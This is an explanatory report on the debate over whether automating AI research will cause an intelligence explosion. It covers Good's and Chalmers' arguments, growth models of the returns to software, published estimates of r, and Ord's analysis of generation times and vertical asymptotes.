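# What Proponents and Skeptics of an Intelligence Explosion Disagree About

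## What each side claims

An intelligence explosion is a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress, caused by AI systems improving AI. The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design even better ones. He wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

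For decades, nobody could do much to test the idea of an intelligence explosion, but people can now at least look for its early stages. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems write most of the code inside the companies that build them, which was not true even a year earlier. Proponents think an explosion is likely once AI systems automate the rest of AI research. Skeptics think it is unlikely, or expect something much weaker. People on either side may think an explosion would be good or bad, and some of the best-known proponents want a pause to prevent one.

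### Good's argument in four premises

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out the reasoning that Good had stated briefly. Suppose people build a machine that is better than people at designing machines. It can design a machine more intelligent than any that people could design. Because people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself, and its successor can do the same. Chalmers concluded that, as long as each machine uses this ability, intelligence will keep rising from one machine to the next.

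An ever-rising sequence is not yet an explosion. To get one, the argument needs four premises, of which Good stated only the first two:

1. Machines can match people at designing machines, and then outdo them.
2. Better designers make better designs, so each machine can build one more capable than itself.
3. The gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next.
4. Nothing outside the loop holds it back.

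Even if every machine designs a better one, their ability may never pass a fixed limit if the gains keep shrinking. Suppose the first machine scores 1, its successor scores 1.5, and each later machine improves by half the previous margin, so that the scores continue 1.75, 1.875 and so on but never reach 2. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" for this reason, and also because the loop can stall if it runs short of something it does not produce, such as human judgment, chips or data.

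Chalmers set aside disasters, a lack of will, and deliberate prevention, which he called defeaters. Most forecasts of an explosion also assume that none of these occurs, so a treaty that stopped AI research would not prove the forecasters wrong. Chalmers also assumed, for simplicity, that intelligence is a single quantity on which any two systems can be compared. Without some such assumption, it is unclear what "better" means in his second premise.

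### What counts as an explosion

Three other things often pass for an intelligence explosion, and a person can believe in any of them without believing in the explosion itself.

A plain speed-up of research differs from an intelligence explosion in how the growth rate changes. If A is the level of AI technology and g is its monthly percentage growth rate, a tool that makes researchers more productive can raise g to a new level, where it stays. In an explosion, g keeps rising as A rises, even though the number of researchers and chips stays the same. For example, if some measure of AI ability used to double every twelve months, a speed-up might shorten the doubling time to six months from then on. In an explosion, successive doublings might take twelve months, then nine, then seven, then five. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, adds that the rise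 in g must last, which rules out a temporary spurt.

The phrase "recursive self-improvement" blurs this distinction. It means that AI contributes to the design or training of its successors. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it to cover everything from an explosion to gains that quickly fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues, by contrast, define an explosion very strictly, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Equations can have this property, but Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects it to happen, because some limit would take over first. Chan and colleagues define an explosion more practically, as a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

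When human-level AI will arrive is a separate question from whether an intelligence explosion would follow. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, yet he took the explosion argument seriously. Someone else could expect human-level AI next year and think that progress would then continue at an ordinary pace.

Finally, an intelligence explosion can be confused with large economic effects, though either could occur without the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats a "technology explosion" and an "industrial explosion" as consequences of advanced AI that each need their own argument. An AI system that never improved again could still change the economy a great deal as firms learned to use it. AI systems might also improve explosively at what Cunningham and colleagues call the "narrow" skills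 of AI research, while the "broad" skills that matter to most businesses lagged behind.

### Three feedback loops

Good's description of machines designing machines doesn't specify which part of the machine improves. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, training data and training methods. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots make more chips and build the factories and mines needed to produce them.

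| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delay in each round | Rough odds that the loop accelerates by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI companies | Training a new model, about three months | 50% |
| Chip technology | Research and design at chip companies | Fitting new technology into factories and printing chips, many months | 65% |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories | Building new factories, years | 80% |

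The odds are Forethought's own judgments, which it calls very rough, and they leave out regulation and conflict. They are higher for the slower loops. Robots that can build everything needed for more robots will double their output whenever they double their numbers, so chip production can accelerate most easily. With all three loops running, Forethought puts the odds of eventual acceleration at about 90%.

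Most of the dispute is about software. Skeptics can accept the chip production loop without giving up much of their position, because each factory takes years to build, which gives everyone time to see the explosion coming. A software-only intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips stays fixed, could happen within months, inside one company, on machines that already exist. It would probably also come first, because the work is entirely digital, and AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them.

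### What the chips are for

A company with a fixed stock of chips can still choose how to divide them among three uses. Research compute runs experiments that test whether new ideas work. Training compute is used for the long final run that produces a finished model. Inference compute runs finished models, including any that work as AI researchers.

The vast workforce that proponents describe would come from inference, or running trained models. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems reach expert level, at running costs like today's, a single leading company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. But a thousandfold increase in cognitive labour, the thinking, coding and judging that goes into research, would not add any research compute. All those researchers would share the same chips for their experiments,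 and their discoveries would still have to go through a training run to produce a new model.

The software loop improves algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability or output a given amount of computing power yields. One way to measure it is to fix a level of performance and track how the cost of reaching it falls. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the cost of matching GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the yearly gain in training efficiency at roughly threefold, on top of a 4.5-fold yearly increase in the physical computing power behind the largest training runs. Multiplied together, these rates give more than tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute", the amount of raw computing power that would have produced the same result without better algorithms.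 The two efficiency estimates are closer to each other than those in the literature as a whole, which, according to Tadepalli, differ by an order of magnitude.

A company can use efficiency gains to run more copies of its AI researcher or to train a better one. Many economic models of an intelligence explosion treat the two as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

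### Who holds what

The boldest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. In *AI 2027*, the group's best-known work, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a scenario in which an explosion happens in 2027. They then considered that the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. In August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. That is roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected that milestone in 2027, unless there was a deliberate slowdown.

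Their main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can check little of this.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, drew on the same report in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence within a year. Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, if nobody slows down, there is a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year (*Paul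 Christiano*, 2026). Tom Davidson of Forethought is less sure of the mechanism, as the even odds for the software loop suggest, but he thinks it likely enough that people should prepare for it now.

Skeptics are less united. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who have debated the *AI 2027* forecasters directly, regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will take decades to spread, as electricity's did. The technologist Ramez Naam has argued that designing a more intelligent mind may get harder faster than the designers get smarter. Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes about them, expects AI to help a great deal with AI research, but he also expects friction and duplicated effort to prevent runaway progress. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the assumption of rapidly accelerating growth, and *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge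 Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists him among the critics who find too little support for it.

Many people fit neither camp. Ege Erdil, who has long argued for slower timelines, discussed the question with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance to an explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Both thought this difference was small compared with their agreement that the world needs a plan. Tadepalli's simulations produce a software-only explosion in 49% of cases. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be strengthening.

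The disagreement is mostly one of degree. The philosopher Dan Williams, himself a skeptic, concedes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) that the strongest skeptical arguments concern speed and scale rather than direction. This matters in practice because even a one-in-five chance of an explosion within a few years is a reason to prepare. It also makes the argument harder to settle. If Erdil is right and no explosion comes before 2029, Kokotajlo will only have lost a bet that he gave his opponent a good chance of winning.

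### Cruxes

Looking for cruxes is a more useful way to compare the two sides. A crux is a question where someone who changed their answer would also change their mind about the intelligence explosion.

One disagreement is whether a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that is superhuman at nearly everything. The AI Futures Project treats this step as another milestone of AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, observes that people who expect slow progress usually disagree because they think the step depends on things like data from fields outside AI. To them, METR's findings about Anthropic are irrelevant even if accurate. The skeptics would have to give ground if automated researchers built a system that excelled at law and biology without new data from either field, and the forecasters would have to if superhuman AI researchers arrived but AI's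 progress in other fields stalled.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answered a reader who uses AI at work every day. The reader wrote that he was seeing nothing like what Patel described, and asked whether Patel had a real job. Patel replied that he had spent a year and a half arguing that current models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. He expects superintelligence by 2030 anyway. The two men largely agree about today's models, so further reports of how AI performs at work would not change either man's mind.

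Evidence may not settle even a well-chosen crux. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that people who disagree about acceleration also hold different assumptions about how AI research works, so each can fit the same new data to their own view. It helps to tie each question to the premise it tests.

### The question behind each premise

1. *Machines can match people at designing machines.* The test is how much of AI research AI systems already do, and what still holds the companies back once code is cheap.
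2. *Better designers make better designs.* This turns on whether intelligence is one ability or many. If it is many, a system could become a superb AI researcher and remain mediocre elsewhere.
3. *The gains do not shrink too fast.* Here the question is whether each improvement pays for the next, which economists express as a number, r, that must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate. The length of each round matters as well, since even growing gains come slowly if every round takes a year.
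4. *Nothing outside the loop holds it back.* Three questions test this: whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, whether AI can keep improving without outside data, and how far progress has to wait for laboratories, factories and other parts of the physical world.

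## Whether each improvement pays for the next

When AI systems do the research, better software gives a company more research labour from the same chips. But people tend to find the easy improvements first, so each one usually takes more labour than the last. An intelligence explosion requires the supply of labour to grow faster than the difficulty of the work. Economists already had a model of these two effects, and most calculations on both sides use some version of it.

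### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. A is again the level of technology, here measured as algorithmic efficiency, and L is the amount of research labour. The speed at which A rises is

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers repeating each other's work and spending time coordinating. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, if λ is 0.6.

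The exponent β, which is above 0, measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the percentage growth rate, g, which comes from dividing both sides by A:

g = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, the growth rate g falls as A rises, so keeping g constant requires continually adding researchers.

AI changes this by making the amount of labour depend on the technology. Suppose AI does all the research, on a fixed stock of chips C. Ord then writes the labour supply as L = C·A, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Putting that into the equation gives

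g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

Now A has the exponent λ−β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates without new chips or people. If β is larger, growth slows. The usual measure is the ratio r = λ/β, known as the returns to software, and progress accelerates exactly when r is above 1.

The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If it is above one, each doubling of effort also more than doubles the AI workforce, which can then supply more than enough effort for the next round.

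Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the full exponent on A in the equation for dA/dt, which is 1+λ−β. Both versions of r equal 1 when λ equals β, but they usually differ otherwise. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.2 in this report and 1.1 in Ord's notation.

Ord also points out that a model like this describes an efficiency explosion, or a "labour explosion", and not strictly an intelligence explosion, because the number of researchers grows while their quality stays the same. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since a company could also spend some of its research effort making the researchers smarter.

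### How fast is an explosion?

An r above 1 sounds like the threshold for something sudden. Working through the numbers shows otherwise.

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r is 1.2. Each time A doubles, the growth rate goes up by a factor of 2^0.1, so the next doubling takes about 93% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes six months, the second takes about 5.6 and the third about 5.2. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to about 90 months, so in the model A goes to infinity after about seven and a half years.

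If β rises to 0.75 and everything else stays the same, r is 0.8. Each doubling then takes about 11% longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing down but never stops.

| | r = 1.2 | Steady growth (r = 1) | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| 6th doubling | 4.2 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 11th doubling | 3 months | 6 months | 17 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 45 months | 60 months | 100 months |

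Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. They take a little under four years in the exploding case and a little over eight in the fizzling case, but an observer would struggle to tell the two cases apart for the first year or so.

The acceleration also depends on the gap between λ and β, which r doesn't fully determine. If β were only 0.2, r would be 3 and the model would blow up after about two years. The length of the first doubling matters just as much, because the length of every later doubling is proportional to it. If millions of AI researchers cut the first doubling to one month, the case with r at 1.2 would blow up after 15 months instead of 90. So a person can accept that r is barely above 1 and still expect a very fast explosion, provided that automation itself greatly speeds up research at the start.

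Ord shows that whether A reaches infinity in finite time depends partly on the shape of the equation and partly on whether successive rounds of improvement can keep getting shorter. The shape matters because some growth is faster than exponential but never reaches a vertical asymptote.

### Do ideas get too hard to find?

The oldest economic argument against an explosion is about β. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easiest fish are caught first, and each later one takes longer to catch. He cites drug development, where a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.

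His main example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the doubling of computer hardware's capacity about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, but the industry kept up that pace by using far more labour and money.

Thorstad anticipates the reply that AI researchers might avoid this. He grants that they would be better than people at mastering a large body of existing knowledge, and that people's difficulty doing so is one reason human research slows down. But he argues that the underlying difficulty comes from the problem itself, so it remains no matter who does the research. This seems right, and most proponents accept it and build a positive β into their models.

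The argument doesn't establish that β is larger than λ, and the semiconductor case suggests that it is smaller. To hold a steady pace through an eighteen-fold fall in productivity, the industry had to raise its research effort about eighteen-fold, a little over four doublings. Over the same 43 years, hardware capacity doubled about 21 times, or about five times per doubling of research effort, so r was about 5. Had chips been able to design chips, with the amount of design work growing in proportion to their capacity, Moore's law would have accelerated despite the decline that Bloom and colleagues measured. It can be true both that ideas are getting harder to find and that progress would accelerate if AI did the research, though AI software may have a much lower r than chips.

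Thorstad adds that even a small rate of decline becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement. This is true, but AI labour also grows at a compounding rate over the same rounds, and comparing λ with β already accounts for both effects.

His argument is stronger if β doesn't stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel uses 50% of the chip's capacity, improving it can yield at most a factor of two. They also consider an AI system good at improving only one of two parts of the training process. If the two parts cost the same, making one of them free only halves the total cost. In either case progress could speed up for a while and then stall, which they call a "growth spurt", and measuring r over the past decade can't rule that out.

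### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r without measuring λ and β separately. They find a period when efficiency and research effort in some field of software both grew at steady rates. The model implies that r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort over that period.

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for computer chess, where rated games give a clean record of each program's strength. Their central estimate was 0.83, a value at which progress would fizzle out. In 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compared rates of progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that r probably lies between 1 and 4. Later that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and separately Ho and Parker Whitfill, added estimates for computer vision and language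 models. Tadepalli collected these results and added one of his own.

| Estimate | Field | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several | none given | 1–4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
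| Tadepalli | Mostly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. The ranges understate the uncertainty, because the estimates depend heavily on what counts as research effort and progress.

Tadepalli's figures show how much the first choice matters. He takes efficiency to grow about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.33 doublings, and staff at leading AI companies to grow about 2.4-fold, or 1.24 doublings. Dividing the first by the second gives an r of 1.07. But companies also spend heavily on chips for experiments, and if experiments count as research effort too, the total has grown about 3.2-fold a year and r drops to 0.8. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector, however, have grown by only about 23% a year, and with that as the denominator r is above 4. None of these choices is obviously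 wrong, because a company benefits from ideas published elsewhere and also spends money on its experiments.

The measures of progress differ even more. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older types of model with and without particular innovations to measure how much each contributed between 2012 and 2023. The innovations accounted for a gain of nearly 7,000-fold, but almost all of it came from changes whose benefit grows with the size of the model. The gain that didn't depend on scale was only about 2.6-fold over the whole period. With that figure for progress and Tadepalli's for staff, r would be about 0.1. At the other extreme, Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate of tenfold a year for all the software involved in training, which would put r at 2.7.

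The low figure matters especially for a software-only explosion. If most past progress produced gains only because companies kept building larger models, it is unclear how much of it would continue with a fixed stock of chips.

### Capability and efficiency

Most of these estimates are about what happens once AI can do everything a human researcher does. Tadepalli's model covers the period before that, when AI can do only some research tasks. It also drops the assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one.

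He treats AI research as a large collection of tasks, and people can work on any of them. *Capability* is the share of the tasks that AI can also do. *Efficiency* is how much research output AI produces on those tasks per unit of inference compute. The company divides its people and chips among the tasks to get the most research done.

The tasks complement each other, so being very good at one only partly makes up for being slow at another. The model represents this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. When σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the total. Tadepalli uses 0.61. At that value, if AI can do half the tasks, the company can do at most about six times as much research as its people could alone, even with unlimited computing power. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit rises to about 370 times.

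So an explosion can fail in two ways. If efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't, the company has plenty of AI labour for the automated tasks but has to wait for its people to finish the others, which economists call a Baumol effect. If capability improves quickly but efficiency doesn't, AI can do nearly everything, but the company has to spread a fixed number of AI workers over more and more tasks. The total workforce stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

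Each failure corresponds to a condition. Let η be the percentage by which efficiency rises when the level of technology A rises by 1%, and μ the percentage by which the share of tasks that only people can do falls. A software-only explosion requires both

- λη > β, for efficiency, and
- λμ > (1−σ)β, for capability.

Dividing each left-hand side by its right-hand side gives a return that, like r, has to exceed 1. The smaller return determines the outcome, so extra progress of one kind can't make up for too little of the other.

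The efficiency return is the 1.07 in the table above. The capability return depends on how fast AI is taking over research tasks. Nobody publishes a full list of those tasks, so Tadepalli estimated the speed indirectly from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes in half its attempts. If longer tasks are harder, and the split of working hours between short and long tasks is known, a longer horizon implies a larger automated share. He estimated that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He credited 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to bigger training runs, which a software-only explosion can't depend on.

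The resulting capability return is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The interval for the efficiency return is 0.45 to 2.52. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that AI is taking over research tasks more than fast enough for an explosion, while efficiency is improving only just fast enough. In the model, lowering the efficiency return by about 6% would prevent an explosion.

The comfortable-looking capability figure rests on little data. Tadepalli estimated the spread of long tasks from only 15 tasks that took skilled people more than four hours, and nobody has estimated σ directly. If either input alone were at its most pessimistic value, the return would still be about 1.4, but if both were, it would fall to about 0.5.

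Tadepalli combined these uncertainties by running 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a plausible range. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, since efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

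The model includes only the inference compute that runs AI researchers. It omits research and training compute, so a shortage of chips for experiments, which may be the largest obstacle to an explosion, can't slow progress in the model. This makes an explosion look easier than it is. Two other simplifications make it look harder. The model assumes that AI never automates the last few research tasks, and it treats an AI system with better research judgment than any human as only a more efficient human. The *AI 2027* forecasters give that kind of judgment a large role. The model's growth rates also come from different periods. The staff figures begin in late 2022, while the main measure of efficiency covers only April 2024 to November 2025.

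### Naam's shortfall

In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, published a month before Tadepalli's paper, Naam (2026) reached a far more negative conclusion. He wrote that, on the best current data, the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He expects AI to keep improving very quickly compared with other technologies, and says he could be wrong.

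Naam's chart of the loop's strength draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, which makes it possible to see what his figure implies. In that model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

1. the return to research, which is r again;
2. how much research effort rises, in percentage terms, when AI becomes more capable;
3. how much more capable AI becomes when its algorithms become more efficient.

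The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1. A loop that would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself therefore has a product between 0.1 and 0.2.

The researchers who built the model estimated a stronger loop than Naam did. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. They calculated that the loop would sustain itself only if each additional point raised research productivity by at least 15%, enough to double it every five points. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimated that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, which doubles it every eight points. These figures put the loop at about 60% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, three to six times Naam's estimate.

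Fairly small differences in the three numbers can produce a gap of that size, because the numbers are multiplied together. Setting each one 31% lower than Cunningham and colleagues do gives a third of their total, and setting each 45% lower gives a sixth.

Naam's reasons for pessimism mostly concern the first two numbers. According to the economics writer Noah Smith's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), OpenAI's data show AI automating only short chunks of the research process, and each gain in capability should produce a smaller speed-up than the last. Keeping up the pace also takes exponentially more money and computing power. Smith cites similar findings by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who show that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the one before. As with Moore's law, rising costs are evidence that β is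 above zero but don't show whether it is above λ.

Naam also argues that there is no sign of acceleration yet, but whether a trend appears to accelerate depends on the scale used to plot it. Efficiency that doubles every year curves steeply upward on an ordinary scale and is a straight line on a logarithmic one. The ECI has no natural unit, so a straight line on it could mean either steady or accelerating growth in what people care about. METR did find that the time horizon has grown faster recently, doubling every 131 days since 2023 compared with every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole.

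This reply weakens the claim that nothing is speeding up, but it doesn't affect the calculation of the loop's strength. Capability appears in that calculation twice, as a cause of research effort and as a result of better algorithms. As long as both steps measure capability with the same index, the index's units cancel out.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes a more damaging reply using a different measure of progress. He cites METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace, mostly thanks to AI. Smith notes that METR could rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but cautions that the finding relies on Anthropic's own index instead of the public one.

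If the finding is right, Naam's figure looks too low, at least for Anthropic. A loop too weak to sustain itself still speeds up progress while staff and chips keep growing. In the model, a loop of strength m eventually multiplies the pace by 1/(1−m). Naam's 0.1 to 0.2 would make progress only 11% to 25% faster, while a strength of 0.5 would double the pace. The comparison is rough because some of AI's help comes from larger training runs rather than better software. Allowing for that lowers the strength implied by METR's finding to perhaps 0.3, closer to Naam's upper figure. Either way, a doubling of the pace is far from enough to show that the loop can sustain itself.

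Cunningham and colleagues don't put much weight on their own number either. In a METR (2026) note, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and consider the second of the three numbers the most uncertain. They review possible obstacles, from data to experiments, and don't find the evidence for any of these overwhelming. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

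### Today's loop and tomorrow's

Naam and Tadepalli disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because Naam asks how strong the loop is now, when people still do much of the research, and Tadepalli asks whether it would become self-sustaining if the trends of the past few years continued.

The three-number formula connects the two. If AI did all the research, and the amount of AI labour rose in step with efficiency, the product of the second and third numbers would be 1. That would leave only r, and so the condition from the start of this section. Today their product is much lower. If r is 1.07, a loop strength of 0.6 implies a product of about 0.56, and Naam's range implies 0.09 to 0.19. The rest of the shortfall comes from research that better AI doesn't yet speed up.

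The disagreement is therefore about whether that remainder will shrink. Tadepalli's capability return of 3.45 is in effect a forecast that it will shrink quickly, as longer time horizons bring more tasks within AI's reach. If he is right, a weak loop today is little evidence that the loop will be weak in a few years. Naam's position is stronger if the remaining tasks are unlike the ones AI has already taken over, so that success on longer coding problems is little evidence of, for instance, an ability to choose which experiments to run. The trend in time horizons can't settle this, because METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and judgments like which experiments to run don't.

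Even if the remainder shrinks, Tadepalli's efficiency return would do little to drive an explosion. With r at 1.07, λ at 0.6 and a first doubling of six months, the growth model takes almost 19 years to reach infinity. If the first doubling took one month, it would take about three years. Forecasts of superintelligence within a year or so of automation therefore depend on a much higher r, a very large jump in the pace of research when AI takes over the work, or gains in the quality of AI researchers that efficiency doesn't capture.

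## How long one round of improvement takes

In the growth model, a gain in efficiency enlarges the AI workforce as soon as someone finds it, but most discoveries take longer to have an effect. If AI researchers think of a better training method, it produces no gain in capability until the company uses it to train a successor. Improvement therefore comes in rounds, and Ord argues that the length of a round limits how explosive the growth can be.

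He calls this length the generation time, after the term in epidemiology for the average time between one infection and the infections it causes.

### When growth reaches infinity

Let Tₙ be the time that the nth round takes, and ΔAₙ the amount by which it raises A, the level of technology. Ord proves that A has a vertical asymptote, a date before which it passes every finite level, exactly when two conditions hold:

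1. ΣTₙ converges, so the generation times add up to a finite number.
2. ΣΔAₙ diverges to infinity, so the gains add up to more than any finite number.

If the times have a finite sum, infinitely many rounds finish before some fixed date, and if the gains have no finite sum, those rounds raise A past every level. If the times have no finite sum, only finitely many rounds happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite at that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A stays below a ceiling however many rounds there are.

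Ord calls growth "singular" if it becomes infinite in a finite time. Growth can't be singular if every round of improvement takes the same amount of time. If each round takes three months, for example, 40 rounds fit into ten years, and 40 finite gains produce a finite total gain, however large each one is. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Growth can still be faster than exponential ("super-exponential"). Suppose every round takes three months, but the first doubles A, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 8 and the fourth by 16. After one year A is about a thousand times higher, and the second year multiplies it by another 67 million. The doubling time falls from three months to one and a half, then to one, and keeps falling towards zero. Because every round still takes three months, A remains finite at every date, though someone who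 tracked only the doubling time might think it was about to become infinite.

In continuous equations, super-exponential growth that never reaches infinity in finite time is rare. In a short note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) showed that if a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at the rate x^(1+1/n), it reaches infinity at time n. An exponent of 2 gives infinity at time 1, an exponent of 1.1 at time 10, and an exponent of 1.01 at time 100. The asymptote disappears only when the exponent is exactly 1. Moravec did find an exception in the growth rate x(1 + log x), which is super-exponential without an asymptote, but squaring the bracket brings the asymptote back.

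Ord argues that when growth comes in rounds, having no asymptote becomes the default rather than the exception, because any minimum length for a round is enough to remove the asymptote.

### Solomonoff's computers

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), which is older than most of this literature, describes how rounds could shrink towards zero once AI does the research that makes computers cheaper. Computing costs were then halving about every four years. Solomonoff assumed that they would halve every two years once the artificial research community was as large as the human one, and faster still as it grew. His equations reach infinity after under five years to more than twenty, depending on how much people spend on the machines. He took this as a sign that the equations stop being valid near that point, but he thought it very likely that the research community could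 grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years.

Ord works through a simpler version, with numbers like those in a 1996 essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that Chalmers quotes. The AI researchers run on the computers that they improve, so when computers double in speed, the researchers think twice as fast and need half as long for the next doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months:

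2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Both of Ord's conditions hold, and computing speed reaches infinity after four years.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because manufacturing new chips takes that long. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, as before, for a total of 3.75 years. The fifth would have taken six weeks but now takes three months, as does every later one. From then on, speed doubles four times a year, a 16-fold increase.

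| Time since the start | Speed with no floor | Speed with a three-month floor | Speed if it simply doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 | 2 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 | 4 |
| 6 years | – | 8,192 | 8 |
| 10 years | – | about 537 million | 32 |

(The figures count only completed doublings.)

The asymptote can appear even if speed doesn't double in every round. In an earlier note, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) assumed that computers produce the knowledge used to make computers faster. He found that growth is exponential if speed rises in proportion to knowledge, but reaches an asymptote if speed rises with the square of knowledge. A similar threshold appears when progress comes in rounds. If the nth generation of machines is n times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on times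 the length of the first round, and the total grows without limit. If it is n² times as fast, they take 1, ¼, 1/9 and so on, and the total approaches about 1.64 times the length of the first round.

### Would anyone notice the difference?

The two middle columns of the table are identical for the first three and three-quarter years. After that, one reaches an asymptote, which is impossible in reality, while the other has no asymptote but still grows so fast that few people would be reassured.

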